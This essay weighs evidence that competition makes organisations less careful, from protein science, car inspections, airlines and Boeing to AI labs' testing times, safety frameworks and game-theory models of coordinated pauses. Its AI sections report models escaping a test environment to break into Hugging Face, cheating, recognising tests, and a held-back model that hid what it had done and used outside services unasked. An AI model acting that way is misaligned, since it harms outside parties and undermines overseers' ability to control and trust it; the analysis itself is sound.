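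The most detailed evidence comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The first team to publish a structure gets more credit than the second. Teams deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data and how many physically unlikely features it has. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used these scores to study 20,434 structures, each the first of its protein.

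Nobody records how many teams are working on a protein, so Hill and Stein estimated each project's potential instead. They predicted how often other scientists would cite its paper, using only facts known before the work began, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers had already discussed the protein. They then compared a project at the 90th percentile of potential with one at the 10th.

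The high-potential project was about 60% more likely to end in a close race between two teams. It took about two and a half months less, where a typical project takes 1.8 years. Its quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower, which on a bell curve would take an average structure to below about three-quarters of the rest. The time estimate is less certain than the quality estimate because it counts only from when a team X-rays its protein crystals, which leaves out growing them, and that can be the longest step.

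Most of the quality gap remained in tests of two other explanations. High-potential proteins might be harder to work on, as large proteins usually are, but accounting for size reduced the gap by only about 10%. Careless scientists might also prefer these proteins, but about three-quarters of the gap remained when Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist.

Their best check uses publicly funded structural genomics groups, whose job is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories, so they had less to lose by coming second. The groups' work also got worse as potential rose, but by much less. If contested proteins are equally hard for everyone, competition accounts for about 0.4 of the 0.7 standard deviations. It could account for more, since the groups may care somewhat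 about being first. But the groups had larger teams and mostly worked on simpler, less studied proteins, so the comparison isn't perfect.

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined a project of their own. Some read that a rival was almost certainly doing the same work, and others read that almost certainly nobody else was. Those with a rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, but their score for planned quality checks was only 3.4% lower. Scientists in most of the other fields surveyed gave similar answers. The choices were hypothetical, only about a tenth of the biologists contacted completed the survey, and people may not like to admit they would cut corners.

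The race can have these effects even if it isn't winner-take-all. Hill and Stein's earlier study of the same field, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), found that teams beaten to a structure were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although they received less attention.

Later teams have made up much of the lost quality. The best version of each structure now in the archive closes about 75% of the gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. But improving a structure usually requires a new experiment, at a typical cost of $120,000, and Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. A poor structure can also be useless for designing drugs until somebody improves it.

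### Inspectors who compete for drivers

In New York State, private garages test whether cars pollute too much. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. After accounting for each car's model, age and mileage, they found that an additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. About 7% of cars failed, so roughly one in 80 failing cars would have passed with one more competitor that close. Competition led to about 39,000 extra passes over the four years.

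The effect is small, but two comparisons suggest that competition caused it. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police garages, were no more lenient when other garages were nearby. Competition also raised pass rates only for cars built before 2001, and the rules for newer cars made a common way of cheating harder. Still, garages choose where to open, and Bennett and colleagues accept that they can't be certain about the cause.

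A more recent study from Chile, *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026), found a much larger effect. The Chilean government decides how many inspection companies may operate in each area, so a station can go from having no competitors to having one on a known date. The study followed older cars in 13 local markets where the government added a competitor, and compared the same car at the same station before and after. The pass rate for emissions tests rose from about 90% to 95%, so stations rejected about half as many cars. Checks of brakes, lights and other safety equipment became more lenient by about the same amount.

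The change was largest where a monopoly ended, and further competitors made little difference. This could explain the small effect in New York, where most drivers could already choose among several garages. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many competing stations, they also found almost no effect.

Fine-particle pollution rose by about 20% in the markets that gained a competitor. Growth in the number of vehicles may explain part of that increase, because the government mostly added competitors where that number was rising. Police records showed no increase in road accidents, perhaps because drivers still learned about faults and repaired them later. The estimated change in pass rates is smaller and less precise without an adjustment for each station's long-term trend.

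Car manufacturers may respond to competition in a similar way. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that detected emissions tests and made the engine run more cleanly during them. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fiercer competition to more cheating in the wider industry.

The behaviour of garages and carmakers is evidence that competition can make companies less careful. Neither group was trying to finish first, so their behaviour is not evidence that haste has the same effect.

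### Airlines after 1978

Until 1978 the US government decided which airlines could fly each route and what they could charge. Congress then began removing those controls. New airlines entered the market and fares fell. Many people feared that airlines would spend less on maintenance and training.

Accidents became rarer instead:

| | 1968 to 1978 | 1979 to 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 387 | 237 |
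| Deaths | 1,955 | 1,139 |
| Accidents per million departures | 6.5 | 3.5 |

Flying had been getting safer for decades, so the fall in accident rates after deregulation doesn't prove that competition was harmless, since they might have fallen faster without it. *Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (Rose, 1987) therefore compared accident rates after deregulation with the earlier trend. The rates were no higher than expected from that trend, and there was weak evidence that they were lower.

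A Cato Institute study of deaths on scheduled domestic flights from 1972 to 1986 found no sign that deregulation had made flying more dangerous, although its researchers had expected it to. Another Cato Institute article reports that Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins, using a different measure, found a statistically significant improvement in safety. The Cato Institute is an American think tank that favours free markets, but Rose's work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology supports the same conclusion.

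Accidents are too rare to rule out a small effect. Chance alone could easily change a total of 237 accidents by about 15, so a 5% increase caused by competition could go unnoticed. Among 35 large airlines between 1957 and 1986, lower profits tended to go with more accidents, particularly at the smaller ones. Competition that pushes an airline close to bankruptcy could therefore make it less safe, even if the industry as a whole does not become more dangerous.

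Passengers' choices probably don't explain airlines' good safety record. Savage (2012), in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, notes that airlines rarely advertise their safety records, and that the records of similar airlines are usually statistically indistinguishable. Deregulation removed controls on fares and routes but left the safety rules in place. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still set standards for aircraft, maintenance and pilots, and a separate government agency still investigated crashes. Airlines couldn't legally cut fares by skipping required inspections.

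### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft manufacturing has a well-documented case of competitive pressure followed by disaster. In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its most popular plane with engines that burned much less fuel. Boeing had been considering a new plane. In July 2011, American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, ordered 260 Airbus planes. The next month, Boeing's board approved putting new engines on the existing 737 instead, which would take years less than developing a new plane.

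The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which could push the plane's nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software that pushed the nose back down. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could trigger it repeatedly. Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual and worked to keep regulators from requiring simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if such training proved necessary. Two 737 MAX planes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019 after the software forced their noses down, killing 346 people.

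After an 18-month investigation, a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that Boeing had been under enormous financial pressure to compete with the A320neo, and had tried to cut costs and protect the schedule as a result. It also found that Boeing had withheld important information and that the FAA had supervised the company badly. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and in a 2016 survey 39% of those who answered said they had felt undue pressure.

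The case shows that a rival's product can influence safety decisions, even in a closely regulated industry with only two large manufacturers. It can't show how often this happens, because investigators examined Boeing so closely only after planes had crashed, and nobody has collected similar evidence on hurried designs that turned out to be safe. We also don't know what Boeing would have done without Airbus. A monopolist saves money by avoiding a new design too, although it would have had less reason to fear that airlines would refuse to pay for training. Competition alone doesn't explain what Boeing did, since Airbus was competing in the same market and had no comparable crashes with the A320neo.

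Regulators later grounded the plane for 20 months in the United States, and Boeing estimated its losses at around $20 billion. The risk of such losses had not been enough to make Boeing fix the software before the first crash or ground the plane after it.

### Racing in the laboratory

Experiments can hold constant many things that differ between companies. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 338 people online to play companies developing a technology. Each played against one other person and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, such as 2.4 instead of 1 against a rival who chose Safe.

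A game lasted nine rounds on average, and the player who was furthest ahead at the end won 100 points. In a tie, each player received 50. The winner, or each player in a tie, then risked losing everything they had earned. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, someone who chose Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything.

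Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their two main predictions, meaning they wrote them down before collecting the data so that they couldn't choose a hypothesis to fit the results. Both predictions failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and a separate test of their willingness to gamble didn't predict their choices.

The rules may explain the first failure. The table gives a player's average earnings over nine rounds against a rival who always chooses Safe:

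| Rounds in which the player chooses Unsafe | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| All nine | 109 | 49 | 12 |

A single Unsafe choice is enough to win, and it greatly increases a player's earnings at every level of risk. Greater risk therefore gives players a strong reason not to choose Unsafe every time, but little reason to avoid it entirely.

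The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that players copied each other. A player who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe had about a 65% chance when a rival had just chosen it. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were also more likely to choose it later.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players in a pair had just chosen Safe, players who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe than players who were ahead. Chance would produce a pattern this strong about 5% of the time in one version of the analysis and about 11% in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates show the opposite pattern. Searching data after predictions fail also makes chance findings more likely, so another experiment should test these results before anyone relies on them.

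The game also leaves out much of what makes an AI race dangerous. Players who chose Unsafe risked only their own earnings, whereas the greatest worry about AI is a hazard that would also harm rivals and the public. The players were individuals earning small sums, not companies with boards, engineers and customers. And every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful alone.

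Leonid Tiokhin and Maxime Derex did make that comparison in a 2019 experiment. Participants collected information before guessing the answer to a puzzle, and some could lose the reward if a competitor guessed first. Those with a competitor collected less information and made more mistakes than those working alone, as the researchers had predicted. The puzzles involved no danger, but the experiment is better evidence that rivalry itself makes people rush.

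### When does competition do harm?

The effect of competition on quality seems to depend on whether customers can judge quality, and English hospitals provide some of the best evidence. In the 1990s the government made hospitals compete for contracts, partly on price. Buyers could see how long patients waited for treatment but not how many died. Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage found that hospitals with more competitors shortened their waiting lists, while more of their heart attack patients died. From 2006, patients could choose their hospital, the government fixed prices, and more information about quality was available. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Propper found that death rates then fell faster where hospitals had more competitors. Prices and information both changed, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

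Quality can fall even when customers can see it, if they want something else. Drivers know that a lenient garage is more likely to pass a polluting car, and they like that because other people breathe most of the pollution. A business might also prefer an AI model with fewer safeguards if the extra danger falls on outsiders. Quality scores for protein structures are public too, but scientists still hurry because being first brings more recognition.

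Outside checks can protect people who can't judge quality or don't bear the harm, if companies can't easily get around those checks. In New York, stricter test rules removed the effect of competition on newer cars. In Chile, stations became more lenient even though government inspectors made unannounced visits every week. Airlines had to follow the same safety rules before and after deregulation, but Boeing's own staff carried out part of the government's check on the 737 MAX.

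The reward for being first also matters. Structural genomics groups had little to gain from beating another team, and the quality of their work fell much less than that of other scientists on the most sought-after proteins. This suggests that scientists might take more care if being first earned them less, even if they still had rivals, although Hill and Stein did not test this.

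## Has competition made AI companies less careful?

Anthropic gave up a promise to pause development partly because of its rivals, and the safety rules of OpenAI and Google also take rivals into account. There is less evidence that competition has made the labs test their models less carefully. Much of it comes from unnamed employees and testers, and other changes could explain the same facts.

### Shorter testing before release

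In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside groups only days to check new models for dangerous abilities. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Insiders said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. A tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations faster. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

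OpenAI had faced a similar complaint about GPT-4o, which it launched on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The *Washington Post* later reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests into a week. Futurism's *We basically failed at the process* repeats one insider's account that the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams.

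*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects testing times from reports by the labs and their testers. The table combines some of these times with the press reports. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI can do without human help, and SecureBio studies biological risks.

| Model | Released | Who tested it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI and outside experts | 6 months |
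| GPT-4o | May 2024 | OpenAI's safety staff | 1 week |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Testing times have probably fallen, but by less than the table suggests. The six months for GPT-4 cover everything OpenAI did to make the model safer between training and release, while most of the other rows cover one group's work. Microsoft's testers, for example, also spent several weeks on GPT-5.

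Labs also release models more often than they did in 2023, so testing each model for less time need not mean less testing overall. Testing 13 models a year for two weeks each takes as long as testing one for 26 weeks. Each of the 13 also differs less from the model before it, so there is less to check. But a two-week test would miss a danger that takes two months to find. One GPT-4 tester told the *Financial Times* that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

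Outside testers were still short of time in 2026. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that they sometimes get days instead of weeks. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and reach its usage limit before they can run large tests. The tests also need more and more computing power. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and recognise when someone is testing them. Competition might explain why testers get so little time, but models would recognise tests even if the lab that built them had no rivals.

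A company can test less often without testing less carefully. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the maximum time between full reassessments of its models from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had made its teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

### What the labs promise

A safety framework is a company's published rules on what tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. In it, the company promised to stop training more powerful models, or to hold back their release, if it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reproduces an August 2026 letter to the labs in which Senator Bernie Sanders quoted this promise. Sanders also quoted 2025 promises by Meta and OpenAI to stop development if a model reached a "critical" level of danger and they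 couldn't make it safe.

When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it added a clause that lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the other developer has done so and judge that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

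The reasoning is that a safeguard achieves little if a criminal can get the same help elsewhere. But if several companies have such a clause, each could weaken its safeguards in response to the others. Suppose OpenAI blocks 95% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks only 50%. OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more protective than its rival. A third lab could then cite both and weaken its own safeguards. How far safeguards fell would depend on how strictly each company judged the effect on overall risk.

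In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its use of its own safety rules might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. A year later, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to separate the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its rivals do from the stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry. It wrote of the stronger safeguards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if careful labs paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic added that this hadn't happened yet, but looked likely enough to prepare for.

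The new framework includes three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model and no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
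| A competitor has a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these requires a delay when a close competitor has weak safeguards. In most of the economic models of races, a lab has the strongest reason to cut its own safeguards in that situation.

Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) blamed the change on a political climate hostile to regulation and on the difficulty of measuring danger. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Some safeguards were also beyond the ability of any single company. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that protecting a model against the most capable spy agencies was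 "currently not possible". A lab with no rivals could wait until it became possible, so competition was part of the reason that even this obstacle led Anthropic to weaken its promise.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research organisation GovAI, treats the dependence on other developers as Anthropic's main justification for the change. The *Wall Street Journal* attributed the change to competitive pressure. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls that explanation an oversimplification that "doesn't seem wrong", and adds that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

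This revision is the clearest direct evidence that competition has weakened safety commitments, because Anthropic gave competition as a reason for it. It doesn't prove that Anthropic became less careful in practice. The revision also requires the company to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some cases, to have outside experts review it. Later that year, Anthropic also delayed a training run to protect the new model from theft.

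Unclear wording can weaken a promise even if it stays in a company's written policy. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, some experts thought the models might already have reached the "critical" level. That level requires a model to find unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this case were serious enough (Fortune, 2026).

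### How outsiders grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for slower AI development, asks a panel of experts to grade companies' safety practices. In the grades published in December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI got C+ and Google DeepMind got C. xAI, Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek each got D, and Alibaba got D−. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people.

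The top three companies got the best grades, which is the opposite of what we would expect if close competition at the frontier were enough to make a company careless. The grades fit the theory that companies take more risks when they are behind, but there are simpler explanations. The leaders have more money for safety work, and governments and journalists watch them more closely. The grades also depend heavily on what companies publish, so a careful but secretive company would do badly. Even a perfect ranking would only compare competitors with each other, so we couldn't use it to learn whether all of them would be more careful with fewer rivals.

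Testers with better access are reluctant to rank the labs. METR explained in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a trial of outside risk assessment, that it had tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid enough nor important enough to its main conclusions. Companies could leave the trial at any time without the public finding out. An assessor who depends on a lab's goodwill for access may find it hard to report that competition is making that lab careless.

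### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found out that its models were responsible.

No published investigation has tied the incident to competitive haste. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI blamed training that had rewarded cheating, test problems that may have been impossible to solve, missing safeguards and a slow response to early warnings. It did not mention competition. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports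 on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. They concentrated on how the models behaved, not on how managers had set schedules or budgets in the months before.

Some of the failures look like those of a company in a hurry. OpenAI already had monitoring that could read its models' written reasoning, but it didn't run this on these tests. It estimates that the current version of the monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. One of its teams had noticed related behaviour in late May, but the managers who handled a connected security problem in July didn't know how serious it was. A company that underestimated its models could have made the same mistakes without being in a hurry. To show that haste was the cause, we would need evidence such as a manager refusing a safeguard to protect a release date.

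Other organisations had similar accidents. Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that models had broken into outside systems during safety tests, and in Meta's case the testing firm had set up the test wrongly. The UK's AI Security Institute is the most informative comparison because it is a government body that doesn't sell models or compete with the labs. It reported 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its own July tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some of their safeguards, and that its live monitoring wasn't good enough to catch the behaviour early. An organisation can therefore make this kind of mistake without being in a commercial race. But competition could still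 have contributed by leading the labs to build powerful models before anyone knew how to test them safely.

Government inquiries might reveal more. By late August, 15 state attorneys general had asked OpenAI for details, and Alabama's had issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop.

### Models held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. In tests the model hid the truth about what it had and hadn't done, and used outside services for things nobody had asked it to do. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had been releasing models very quickly, including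 three others that month, and could have announced this one at its developer conference the next day.

OpenAI hasn't said what the decision cost. Its annualised revenue was about $40 billion in August, so if the new model would have raised sales by 5%, each month without it would cost about $170 million. OpenAI can afford that, but it is a real sacrifice while Anthropic is taking its customers.

This is good evidence that close competition doesn't always make a lab release a model it considers unsafe. It is weaker evidence about dangers that customers can't see. A business that asks a model to manage its files will eventually notice if the model lies about the result, so releasing GPT-6.1 Astra could have damaged OpenAI's sales. OpenAI was also under outside pressure. Beaumont (2026) points out in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that AI executives were due to meet President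 Trump the next day.

OpenAI accepted real delays only after its models had attacked another company, Hugging Face. In August it paused part of its training and moved staff to safety work, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the attack and to early evidence that its coming Astra model might reach the critical level for cyberattacks. It still released GPT-6 Astra in September. Most of its other work had continued, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, which quotes Marius Hobbhahn of the safety group Apollo Research saying that everyone in the race "has an incentive to work at breakneck speed".

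Anthropic has held back models too. It kept the first version of Claude from the public in 2022, months before ChatGPT took most of the market. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, only to selected organisations so they could repair their software first. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The 2022 decision is the best evidence for his claim, because it turned out to cost so much. A limited release costs less, because the selected organisations can still become customers and a lab short of chips might not be able to serve everyone anyway.

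A cautious release isn't always the company's own choice, and it doesn't always make everyone safer. The Trump administration made the labs limit their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release, according to Platformer. As a result, Hugging Face couldn't use the best American models to defend itself in July and turned to Chinese ones.

### Can a leading lab start a race to the top?

Amodei's "race to the top" is the idea that a successful lab can make its rivals more careful by attracting recruits and publishing its safety methods. He writes that this works best when the careful lab is ahead, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The strategy therefore improves safety overall only if the added care among rivals outweighs the risk from the extra speed.

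The best evidence that competition can make AI companies more careful is the spread of safety frameworks. OpenAI published one three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed five months later. Anthropic says other companies have also adopted filters similar to those it built to block help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have since begun requiring developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

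*Two Anthropics* objects that the labs may have written similar rules because they faced similar pressure from governments. The dates partly support this. Leading labs made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, before any of them had a safety framework. The British government then asked companies to publish their safety policies ahead of its AI summit that November. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write frameworks. Google DeepMind had published its framework four days earlier, and Meta published its own in February 2025, just before the deadline those companies had agreed to.

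Both explanations could be true. Officials may have found it easier to ask for frameworks because Anthropic had shown that a company could write one. But METR's predecessor had also worked on the idea and promoted it to the industry, so other labs might have adopted it without Anthropic. Imitation can also lower standards. Within about a year, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all added or strengthened conditions about their rivals, though each could have come up with the idea independently.

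Safety practices spread most easily when they cost little or when recruits and customers can see them. A framework mostly takes staff time to write. The filters cost more, but Anthropic found the cost reasonable. But a lab that copies a long pause loses sales and may fall behind, and Anthropic itself stopped promising one. *Two Anthropics* suggests comparing how quickly safety practices and new abilities spread, and concludes that abilities were spreading faster as of May 2026.

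Outside testing has grown despite the competition. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests of new OpenAI and Anthropic models in 2026, as well as two broader reviews of risk. Amodei writes that Anthropic now has evaluators working inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and that the White House accord recommends similar steps to other companies. Since August, labs have been able to choose to give the US government up to 30 days to examine a model before release. Nolan notes that the rules are secret and that open-weight models appear to be exempt. METR's predecessor had already tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but the evaluators inside Anthropic, the broader risk reviews and the government's examinations all came later.

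It is harder to tell whether the labs have put more of their own people on safety, because they don't publish comparable staff numbers. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a new team working on how to control very capable AI. *Fortune* later reported that the team never got that much. OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, resigned and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". His statement fits the claim that commercial pressure took resources from safety, but he had just left after a long disagreement with management.

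Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that the companies created much of the pressure themselves. He told Axios that the race might not have become so intense if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

### Why the cause is hard to establish

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI gained closer rivals, but it also gained many more customers, automated its tests and lost many of its early safety researchers. Its models went from answering questions to doing long tasks on their own. Any of these changes could have affected how carefully OpenAI worked, so the effect of competition is hard to isolate. The risks also grew, so a lab could do twice as much safety work as in 2023 and still face more danger.

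Every frontier lab has rivals, so there is no lab without competition to compare them with. The nearest example may be OpenAI in 2019, when it faced far less commercial pressure than it does now. That February it announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing text, but it withheld the full version for nine months in case people used it to spread lies, though the model was harmless by today's standards. This caution fits the idea that less competition allows more care. But OpenAI was also a nonprofit with almost no customers when it announced GPT-2, so it had little revenue to lose by waiting, regardless of competition.

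A fairer test would compare the same lab when it was ahead and when it was behind. If competition reduces care, we would expect the lab to test for longer when it has a comfortable lead and to cut testing short when a rival is about to overtake it. We would need the dates when testing began and ended, and any earlier release date the lab had planned. Only a few testing times are public, and they often come from different testers. Leads at the frontier also last only weeks or months, so a lab may never feel far enough ahead to test for longer.

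## Would AI companies slow down if their rivals did?

If rivalry determines the pace of AI development, we should expect a lab to slow down once it can be sure that its rivals have. If the technology itself or the founders' ambitions determine it, a rival's slowdown should make little difference.

Two lab leaders have said they would like to slow down together. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, a questioner asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

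Fudenberg and Koh quote both men in *Racing to Ruin* and take their answers as a sign that each firm would rather slow down, but only if its rivals do. The answers would fit a prisoner's dilemma equally well, because there too both sides prefer joint restraint to a race. The two cases differ in how a lab would behave after its rival had slowed down. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would speed ahead to gain an advantage.

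### When a firm will stop only if its rival stops

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance at the same speed until each stops for good. A firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. While either firm continues, a disaster could end both firms' profits forever. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning money from what they have built.

Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 25%, and firms discount future income by 10% a year. The danger is measured by a hazard rate, h. A rate of 1 a year means a 63% chance of disaster within a year, and a rate of 0.45 means a 36% chance. For every dollar of current yearly profit, a firm can then expect future profits worth:

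Both stop: 1/0.1

Both continue: 1/(0.1 + h − 0.5 + 0.25)

Only the rival stops: 1/(0.1 + h − 0.5)

Only this firm stops: 1/(0.1 + h + 0.25)

| | Hazard rate of 1 | Hazard rate of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 10 | 10 |
| Only the rival stops | 1.7 | 20 |
| Both continue | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| Only this firm stops | 0.7 | 1.3 |

At the higher hazard rate, a firm whose rival has stopped gets a payoff of 10 by stopping and 1.7 by continuing, so it has no reason to cheat. If its rival never stops, the firm gets 0.7 by stopping and 1.2 by continuing. Each firm does best by matching the other, so it will stop only if it trusts its rival to stop too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. At the lower hazard rate, a firm does better by continuing whether or not its rival stops, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

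The dividing line is a hazard rate equal to the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit. In this example that is 0.5, or a 39% chance of disaster within a year. Few people would consider a risk just below that level to be low. The line is so high because the firms in the model care only about profit. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew ninefold in the first ten months of 2026, and a firm that expected such growth from its own progress would accept even more danger. Executives who also care about their own or other people's lives would want to stop at a much lower risk.

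### Slow news and weak trust

In the dangerous case, the firms always stop if each can see immediately when the other stops and each knows that the other is rational. A firm that stops knows its rival will see this and then want to stop too.

Stopping first is less attractive when the rival takes time to notice. Suppose the hazard rate is 1 and a firm needs a year on average to find out that its rival has stopped. The firm that stops first has an expected payoff of 4.7, compared with 6.9 for the firm that stops second, because the second firm keeps advancing and risking disaster until it finds out. Both payoffs are much higher than the 1.2 from racing forever, but each firm would rather stop second, so both may wait.

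If news travels slowly enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, and a race can continue until disaster strikes. In this example, the average delay must exceed 15 years for that to happen. With a hazard rate of 0.6, the threshold falls to seven years, because racing is less dangerous and a firm gains less from ending it.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival might never stop, whatever happens. With a hazard rate of 1 and an average delay of two years, their formulas give three zones of trust:

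| Chance each firm gives that its rival is willing to stop | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Neither firm ever stops |
| 9% to 17% | Willing firms may both stop at once, or may never stop |
| Above 17% | Stopping first can be worthwhile, so an endless race becomes less likely |

In the middle zone, a firm will stop on an agreed date if it expects the other to do the same, but won't stop first. In the top zone, the chance that two firms that are willing to stop will race forever falls quickly as trust rises. If each gives the other a 50% chance of being willing to stop, the chance that they race forever is at most 4%.

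The trust needed is low because a disaster is so likely in this example. With an average delay of one year, firms need about 11% trust before a race stops being certain if the hazard rate is 1, and about 25% if it is 0.6.

A small improvement in monitoring can sometimes make cooperation harder, even where a large one would help. Suppose each firm has 10% trust in the other. If each takes an average of two years to learn whether the other has stopped, both can stop on an agreed date. If the delay is one year, neither will stop, because each does better to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. If the delay is six months, stopping first can be worthwhile, and the race may end.

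### Slowing down without stopping

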